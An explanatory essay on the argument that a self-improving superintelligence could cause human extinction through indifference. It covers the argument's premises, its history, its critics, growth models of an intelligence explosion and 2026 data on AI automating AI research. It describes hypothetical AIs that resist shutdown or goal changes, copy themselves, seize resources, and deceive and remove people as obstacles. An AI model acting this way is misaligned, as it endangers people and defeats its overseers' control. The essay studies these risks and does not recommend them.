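# The argument that a self-improving superintelligence could cause human extinction through indifference

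## The argument, its premises and its origins

The indifference argument holds that an AI able to improve itself could become far more capable than humanity, that its goals could give people no weight, and that it would pursue those goals with resources people need to live. People would then die, even though killing them was not its goal. The oldest part of the argument dates from 1965. Its best-known advocates are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

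The argument concerns a superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom's 2003 paper, gives two examples that do not qualify. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, was good only at chess. The scientific community can do a great deal that no single scientist can, but it is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

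A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal, as a traveller wants a bus ticket in order to reach a destination. "Wants" is shorthand for goal-oriented behaviour. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the argument, calls an AI goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has anything like human desires or emotions. The chess program Stockfish is goal-oriented in this sense because it switches to another plan when an opponent blocks one, and no opponent can get it to play less hard.

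### The six premises

1. AI can improve itself far past human level. AI systems that do AI research well would design more capable successors, which would design still better ones. This loop is recursive self-improvement. If it speeds up with each round and takes AI far past human level in a short time, it is an intelligence explosion. (See "How AI could improve itself, and whether the process would speed up".)
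2. Such an AI could overpower humanity. Its lead would be large enough for it to get its way against everyone else combined, a position that Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. (See "Whether greater intelligence would give an AI power over humanity".)
3. Its final goals may give people no weight. The AI may end up with goals that its developers did not intend and would not endorse, which researchers call misalignment. (See "Why an AI's goals might give people no weight".)
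4. Most goals favour acquiring resources. Energy, matter and computing power help with almost any project, so agents with very different final goals would all seek them. (See "Why most goals would favour acquiring resources".)
5. The AI would take enough to matter. Its demands would not stop at some modest share that leaves people's needs untouched. (See "How much an AI would take".)
6. People would not survive the taking. They would lose something they cannot live without, or the AI would remove them first, and it would have no sufficient reason to spare them. (See "How an indifferent AI could kill everyone" and "Whether an AI would spare people because sparing them is cheap".)

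The first three premises are about what can, could or may happen, and the last three about what would follow if it did. Together they support the conclusion that extinction is possible. Anyone who wants to call it likely has to assign probabilities to the steps, as discussed in "How the premises combine into a probability". The evidence from existing systems, covered in "What the behaviour of present AI agents shows", mainly concerns goals and resource-seeking.

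The outcome also depends on which premise fails. If people survive the AI's taking of resources but the other premises hold, they would live on in a world they no longer run. Writers on AI risk call this disempowerment, meaning humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. If the AI's goals do give weight to people, it would instead use the same enormous capability on their behalf.

### Indifference and hostility

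In this argument, indifference means giving people's survival no weight, or almost none, as a final goal. Hostility means wanting people harmed for its own sake. Builders who clear a site may kill the ants living there out of indifference, without wanting to harm them.

A builder pours a foundation over an anthill without thinking about the ants, and they die as a side effect. A week later another colony nests in the site's electrical box and keeps shorting the circuit, so the builder puts down poison. This time the builder means to kill the ants and chooses an effective method, but only because they are in the way. The colony would have lived if it had nested ten metres away. That evening a passer-by burns a few ants with a magnifying glass for fun. Only the passer-by is hostile, and moving the ants out of the way would not save them from someone whose aim is to harm them.

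The poisoning is the easiest case to mistake for hostility. Indifference, as defined here, concerns what an agent wants, however much attention it pays to people. An AI that removed people as obstacles might study them closely, deceive them and plan against them for years. It would still be indifferent, because it would have no reason to keep killing them once doing so stopped serving some other goal.

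In the physicist Stephen Hawking's version of the ant story, a hydroelectric project floods an anthill, although the person in charge bears the ants no malice. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking said in answers to readers' questions that Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) had drawn the same contrast in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They regarded as science fiction the robot rebellion in which machines come to resent their low status as a primate would. They were concerned instead that humans need scarce resources to survive and that an AI may have other uses for those resources. For example, they wrote, an AI could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and people would probably not survive if it found uses for that energy that served its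 goals better than supporting human life.

MIRI describes three routes to extinction, none of which involves hatred. In two of them, people die mainly as a side effect, either because the AI diverts air, sunlight, water or food to other uses, or because its self-replicating machinery gives off so much waste and heat that the Earth becomes uninhabitable. In the third, the AI kills people because they could threaten it, at least by building a second superintelligence with different goals.

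### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of what later writers added to the argument concerns that condition.

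Bostrom's 2003 paper supplied the story that most people know. It imagines a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the thought experiment, explains that the story uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips have none of the emotional load of curing cancer or winning wars. The story illustrates well how indifference could kill, but it isn't evidence that a real AI would end up with so crude a goal. Bostrom's paper recommends building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, on the grounds that it will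 probably come sooner or later and could protect people from other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology.

The paperclip story gave no reason to think that other goals would lead to the same outcome. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered one in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which opens with a robot that plays chess. He argued that, without special precautions, even this robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety".

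In the same year, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, wrote the sentence that became the argument's slogan. An AI would feel neither hatred nor love for you, it runs, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." Yudkowsky had just described an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, which could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Such an AI would use people's atoms along with everything else unless its goals gave it a reason to make an exception. It would be strange for an AI to kill people for their atoms alone, since all human bodies together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass.

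Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, introduced the names still used for two of the premises. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so an AI would not become kind simply by becoming more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on Omohundro's work, is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and leaves open how hard any of them would be to build. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined both theses with the idea of an intelligence explosion and brought the argument to a general readership.

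The most emphatic version is *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares (2025). The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, finds three explicit premises in it: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. According to the review, the book depends on two further premises that it barely argues for. The claim had strengthened from "could" to "almost surely" in the twenty-two years since the paperclip paper. MIRI now advised the opposite of what Bostrom had, and wanted progress towards superintelligence halted until developers knew how to give it the right goals.

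### The advocates' own lists

Yudkowsky set out the standard premises in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). Three of the five theses are the intelligence explosion, orthogonality and convergent instrumental goals. The other two concern human values. The complexity thesis is that even an idealised account of what people want has high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest program that would produce it is long. An AI with random goals would therefore be very unlikely to have human ones. The fragility thesis is that a goal system that is 90% right does not secure 90% of the value, much as dialling nine of ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. Yudkowsky's example is an alien species that shares nearly all human values but hardly gets bored. It might use most of its computing power to replay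 a single best experience with slight variations.

These two theses explain why well-meaning developers might fail, but they prove less about extinction than they may seem to. Fragility is a claim about how much value the future would have, and a future that has lost most of its value could still have people in it. The 2013 text also limits the argument to AIs that don't love people, noting that an AI that does will not want to break them up for spare atoms.

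In 2016 Yudkowsky summarised the case in four statements for the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic. The first three were orthogonality, instrumental convergence, and the possibility of rapid capability gain or large differences in capability. The fourth was the conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem to solve.

MIRI's 2025 introduction makes five key points: AI capability has no ceiling at the human level; a superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented; it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals; building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous; and a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without such a response. Goal-orientation is the newest of these premises. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because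 plans are repeatedly disrupted and only a system that persists will finish.

| Premise | *Five theses*, 2013 | Statements put to Caplan, 2016 | *The Problem*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can improve itself far past human level | Intelligence explosion | Rapid capability gain | No ceiling at human level |
| It could overpower humanity | No separate entry | Large capability differences | Within "lethally dangerous" |
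| Its goals may give people no weight | Orthogonality, complexity, fragility | Orthogonality | Wrong goals |
| Most goals favour acquiring resources | Convergent instrumental goals | Instrumental convergence | Within "lethally dangerous" |
| It would take enough to matter | No separate entry | No separate entry | Within "lethally dangerous" |
| People would not survive the taking | No separate entry | No separate entry | Within "lethally dangerous" |

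None of the lists includes the last two premises as separate entries. A reader could accept that almost any AI would want more resources and still ask how much more, and whether it would leave people somewhere to live. *The Problem* argues for these premises in its account of the three routes to extinction, while the two earlier lists rely on the remark about atoms.

### Where critics part ways

Caplan answered the four statements one at a time. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the orthogonality statement too full of jargon to judge. He wrote only "Agree" in reply to instrumental convergence, including the paperclip maximiser. He denied rapid capability gain, "at least in spirit". He thought the economist Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky on that question, and said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son was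 old enough to drive in ten years. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities before the ten years were up. He also complained that anything is literally a "possibility", and asked for a probability and a date.

Caplan also denied the conclusion. No creature is automatically nice, including humans, so he thought the lack of a guarantee was a weak reason to worry. In his view, the argument needs the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that premise plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose, and un-nice governments already exist.

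The correction is logically fair, but Caplan's own position is less secure. One reader, John, commented that instrumental convergence seems to imply that people could easily make a dangerous AI by accident, with no malevolent government involved. Caplan's best reply is to deny that an AI would gain capability rapidly, because other people can contain an AI with careless goals if it is no more capable than a company or a ministry. His rejection of the conclusion therefore rests largely on his view of how fast and how far an AI's capabilities would grow.

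In a reply under the post, Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter and declined to name a year for human-level AI. But he said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AI passed a no-holds-barred Turing test, which would require it to imitate a human across everything that an hour's conversation can test.

People who share many of MIRI's fears also disagree about how quickly AI would surpass humans. In the comments on *The Problem*, a critic attacked its statement that AI vastly outstrips every human at a task as soon as, or very soon after, it can do the task at all. The critic cited chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming as apparent counterexamples. A MIRI contributor conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic" and proposed a milder claim, that professionals usually become unable to compete within a handful of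 years. The reply was that this weakens the case for a takeover, because the world would already have had several years of roughly human-level AI before wildly superhuman AI arrived. One participant estimated that a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely. A commenter on MIRI's side answered that AI developed slowly would still become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the people in charge of it would still have to get it right the first time.

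Other critics' objections are not about speed. The blog Bayesian Investor accepts that AI is not capped at human-level intelligence, and differs from MIRI chiefly over how hard it is to align an AI adequately, that is, to give it goals its developers would endorse. Caplan's readers discussed what an indifferent AI would leave behind. One suggested that it might ignore people and move into space, where conditions suit its projects better, and quoted the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber as saying that people are much smarter than ants but have not exterminated them, apart from the few that invade people's homes. Another replied that ants do useful ecological work for people, and that a superintelligence might not need anything that people do.

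## How AI could improve itself, and whether the process would speed up

Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at everything would also design better machines. Its successor would be an even better designer. The case that an AI would gain capability rapidly starts from this argument, but Caplan denied that the gains would be rapid.

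This reasoning implies a better successor but not an intelligence explosion, because it has no premise about how much better each machine would be than the last. Suppose the first machine improves on itself by 10%, the next by 5% and the next by 2.5%, with the gain halving every time. Each machine would be better than the one before it, but none would be more than about 21% better than the first.

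The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied a premise, the proportionality thesis, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. Under this thesis, an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the gains compound. The fiftieth machine is then more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers, assuming intelligence can be measured on a scale where such a number makes sense. Chalmers listed diminishing returns among the obstacles that could make the thesis fail. The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes, so fifty generations might take an afternoon or a thousand years.

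In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort applied to the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Once the AI does most of the design work itself, optimisation power rises in step with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance also rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel and growth is only linear. If it falls, each doubling comes sooner than the last. The equation is close to a definition, so it can't be used to predict which of these would happen. Economists who study research use a version with parameters that people can at least try to estimate.

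### The growth model

Let S stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work an AI gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let L stand for research labour. The model is:

dS/dt = k S^(1−β) L^λ

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. At β = 0, a team of fixed size improves software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

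Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, k S^(−β) L^λ. While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If L grows at a steady rate, software's growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate, so software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research.

If AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L then grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Better software raises the growth rate by adding researchers (λ) and lowers it by using up the easy improvements (β). Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning r exceeds 1.

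Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With β = 1, that factor is 2^(1−r). At r = 1.2 it is about 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. The doubling times then form a geometric series whose infinite sum is only 7.7 times the first doubling time. At r = 0.8 the factor is about 1.15, so software still improves without limit, but each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

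In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought assumes that AI software has recently doubled every three months. Its median guess is that fully automating AI research would speed this up eightfold, so the first doubling would take about eleven days.

| r (with β = 1) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings in the first year |
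|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | About 13 |
| 1.0 | The same | 32 |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | Infinitely many, all within three months |

The thirteen doublings in the top row also matter, although the bottom row gets most of the attention. They equal more than three years of software progress at the earlier pace of four doublings a year. AI could therefore go far past its starting point even if progress began slowing right after the handover. While an intelligence explosion in the strict sense needs r above 1, AI could improve itself far past human level without meeting that condition.

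Setting β = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but exaggerates the acceleration. An r of 1.2 then requires λ = 1.2, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, and modellers usually cap λ at 1. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first, instead of 7.7 times. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so also depends on β and λ.

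The doublings could not continue forever. Even the best program needs some minimum number of operations to do a given task, a given set of data contains only so much information, and a fixed stock of chips performs a finite number of operations per second. As software approaches these limits, improvements must become harder to find, until r falls below 1 and finally to zero. An r above 1 therefore means that progress accelerates only for a while, and much depends on how far away the end of that acceleration is.

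### What r might be

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled every six months while research effort doubled every year, r would be 2. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of efficiency gains, which vary a lot by field. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models it halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of fixed quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, although cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that. Forethought chose six months as its estimate, roughly midway between the two language-model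 figures.

Forethought used the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. But researchers also had far more chips to experiment with every year. The gains came partly from those chips, and a comparison with headcount alone attributes them to people's thinking.

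The later Forethought paper adjusts for this and for AI researchers becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous. It estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that the probability of progress accelerating after the handover is about 60%. That probability follows directly from the chosen endpoints, because the simulation spreads r evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. If the upper end had been 2.5, the probability would have been 50%.

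The paper defines full automation as replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much research labour. The estimated speed-up in software progress, a factor of 2 to 32, is based partly on a survey of five researchers, whose answers for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20. The weakest estimate is of how far software efficiency could improve before reaching its limits. Forethought puts this at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude and says the figure involves a fair amount of guesswork.

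With these inputs, Forethought estimates a 60% chance that AI would make at least three years' worth of progress in one year or less, and a 20% chance that it would make at least ten years' worth. A year's worth of progress means overall AI progress at recent rates, from chips and software combined, although the simulation holds the number of chips fixed. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, from ChatGPT. The simulated progress would start from AI that already matched top human experts at every part of AI research.

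In the middle of Forethought's range, most of this progress comes from the large jump at the start, and little comes from a runaway feedback loop. The simulation lowers r by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling, so a starting value of 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of those doublings. Only the upper part of the range, where r starts high and the ceiling is far off, resembles Good's picture. Forethought therefore places itself between Bostrom, who found a transition from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks plausible, and Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubted that a software-only explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

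### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

A researcher who thinks of a better training method needs chips to test it. The growth model above includes only labour, so it can't show what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same.

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with this formula:

output = [aC^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here output is effective research effort, C is computing power for experiments, a is the weight on computing power, and ρ (rho) sets how well one input can stand in for the other. If ρ is positive, the two are substitutes, and enough of either can make up for a lack of the other. If it is negative, they are complements, like lorries and drivers. With a = 0.5, ρ = −1 and C fixed at 1, one unit of labour gives an output of 1, ten units give 1.8, and the 900 units in Forethought's scenario give just under 2. In this example,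 adding labour without adding computing power can at most double research effort.

That example is severe. At ρ = −0.2, the inputs are still complements, but output is capped at 32 times its starting level instead of twice, and a lot could happen before research reached that cap. How much a chip bottleneck limits research therefore depends on the value of ρ. Forethought's simulation uses ρ = 0, the borderline case in which more labour always helps, though by less and less. This choice slows the explosion, but it rules out a hard cap by assumption.

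Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the missing number from the behaviour of AI companies. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, the familiar condition. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, and an explosion requires improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. Under that condition, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

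The estimate relies on the fact that computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily swap one for the other, it should respond by buying far more computing power per employee than if it needs them in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using raw computing power as the input, they estimated σ = 2.58, which makes it a strong substitute for labour.

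They then tried a different input, the number of experiments a company can run on models close in size to its largest. Each of these experiments has become more expensive, even though chips have become cheaper, because the largest models have grown so quickly. This input gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. Whether the same 27 observations support an explosion or rule one out therefore depends on what counts as an experiment.

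The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. If the first estimate described the companies correctly, accounting for the size of their training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely.

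Researchers' impressions suggest that computing power matters but doesn't strictly limit progress. In interviews for the AI 2027 scenario, which Forethought cites, AI researchers thought that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their progress by only 40%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports a survey of what staff would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Staff evidently valued each percentage of computing power somewhat more than the same percentage of headcount. However, both sets of answers concern modest changes to present-day teams, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by hundreds.

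AI researchers could work around a shortage of computing power by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, although that helps less if the models worth experimenting on keep growing. Training each new generation of AI can take months, which is a separate obstacle, but Forethought expects efficiency gains to shorten that too. The number of chips in the world would not in fact stay fixed. Assuming that it does is a way to test whether better software alone would be enough.

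### Thorstad's five doubts

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

He first argues that predicting accelerating growth sustained over many orders of magnitude is extraordinary and so needs strong evidence. This seems right. An estimate of r with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6 is not strong evidence, and Forethought itself has little confidence in its specific figures. But while the argument counts against confidence that there will be an explosion, it doesn't give comparable support to confidence that there won't be one.

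Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. The standard example is from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. On its face, this suggests that AI self-improvement would also get harder as it went on.

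The reply is that progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns, as the chip figures illustrate. An eighteenfold rise in effort is a little over four doublings, and in the same four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings of output, so r was about 5, even though each improvement was harder to find than the last. There was no explosion because denser chips didn't do the work of chip engineers. If output had fed back into research, as it does in the model, it would have grown much faster than the difficulty did. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but the explosion fails only if β is larger than λ.

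The third reason for doubt is that a process with several necessary parts can go no faster than its slowest part. This is a more general form of the compute objection, and the estimates of σ do not rule it out. It is the strongest reason for doubt, because such a bottleneck would prevent an explosion at any ordinary value of r. The fourth reason is that physical constraints eventually end every such process. Advocates can accept this. The dispute is over how much improvement is possible before those limits are reached, and neither side has much better than educated guesses about that.

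Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence may grow far more slowly than the things that produce it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. One difficulty is that "linear" depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with a 400-point lead corresponding to odds of ten to one at any level of play, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Another difficulty is that the feedback loop runs on research labour, and a lab can get more of that by running more copies of its AI. Thorstad's doubt is stronger when applied to the further step from a large number of AI researchers to a superintelligence. Forethought borrows an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain in effective computing power might allow a thousand times as many copies, each thinking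 four times as fast and significantly more capable, though the gain in capability is much the hardest part to check.

### How much of AI research AI was doing in 2026

Until recently, people had to argue about whether AI self-improvement would speed up from the history of computer chips and chess programs. By 2026, AI companies were using AI systems in their own research and publishing figures about it. None of these figures measures r, because a company that hands more of its tasks to AI every month will speed up for a while whatever the value of r, just as a factory does when it installs machines. Measuring r would require observing how the pace of research changes after people stop being the limit, and no company had reached that point.

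*When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and not their value.

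A second reason for caution is that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts taking as long as before, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. If coding is half of a researcher's work and becomes eight times as fast, the work as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic had already run into this, as human review of new code became a bottleneck. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued that if coding had been half the job and everything else were a strict bottleneck, engineers would have no use for more than twice as much code. The actual increase was eightfold, so either engineers have moved towards work that uses more code, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code was. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed about the modelling.

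OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure inputs, and spending on agents shows only that researchers expect something from them. OpenAI noted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more and more of researchers' effort and become the new bottlenecks.

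Tests with a fixed goal are better evidence of ability. Every time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code for training a small AI as much as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speed-up. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold, on a task where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't imply a 52-fold speed-up in real training. The comparison with people on the same code is still fair, and the model does far better. In another experiment, Claude agents spent 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 97% of the performance gap that defined success. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring,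 and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of about an hour and a half in March 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours a year later, which fits a doubling roughly every four months. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) then added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The fastest gains have come in coding and mathematics,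 where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks are useful for training as well as testing, so models may improve faster on them than on other tasks.

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research "under human direction", including work that would take a skilled person several days. Yet in October it estimated that agents working alone completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The September report had also found that over half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so "under human direction" is an important part of the definition.

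Even so, both success rates have risen steeply, from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the technology site iXBT. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

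In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam converted the companies' own figures into time horizons at a stricter standard of 80% success. They came to about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas extrapolating from benchmarks would predict several hours. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert in a codebase finishes a job much sooner. Naam allows for up to a tenfold difference from this and still finds the benchmark-based estimates several times too high.

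People have kept their clearest lead over AI in judging what to work on. Anthropic tested this judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human choice had room for improvement. On 127 other moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is good evidence that models are improving, but it doesn't show that they choose better than researchers do.

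Models also did poorly on other tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. Some researchers at OpenAI complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that someone has to check closely before scaling it up, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The company's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, though some who worked on the initial training stage had developed ideas together with an agent.

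Anthropic answers that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI is good at that. Even if people still had to choose the direction, each of them would steer far more work. This argument supports a large speed-up, but a limited one. If choosing directions takes 5% of the effort and people keep doing it at the same pace, automating everything else can make research at most twenty times as fast. An explosion would require AI to take over that 5% as well.

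Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open language models, expects "lossy self-improvement" that falls short of an explosion. Lambert thinks models will become central to building their successors, but that friction will reduce the gains from each cycle. For instance, agents working in parallel repeat each other's work, and automated research does best on narrow targets that are easy to measure. In the growth model, this corresponds to a low λ.

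METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the whole loop. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, drawing on internal test scores, records of computing power and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders largely cannot check the 80% estimate.

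The twofold figure also depends on the method used. It relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but that is only one of the inputs. At OpenAI, where agent use was also surging, the equivalent index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for frontier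 models since late 2024. The periods differ, but OpenAI's rate appears to be about a sixth higher, not double.

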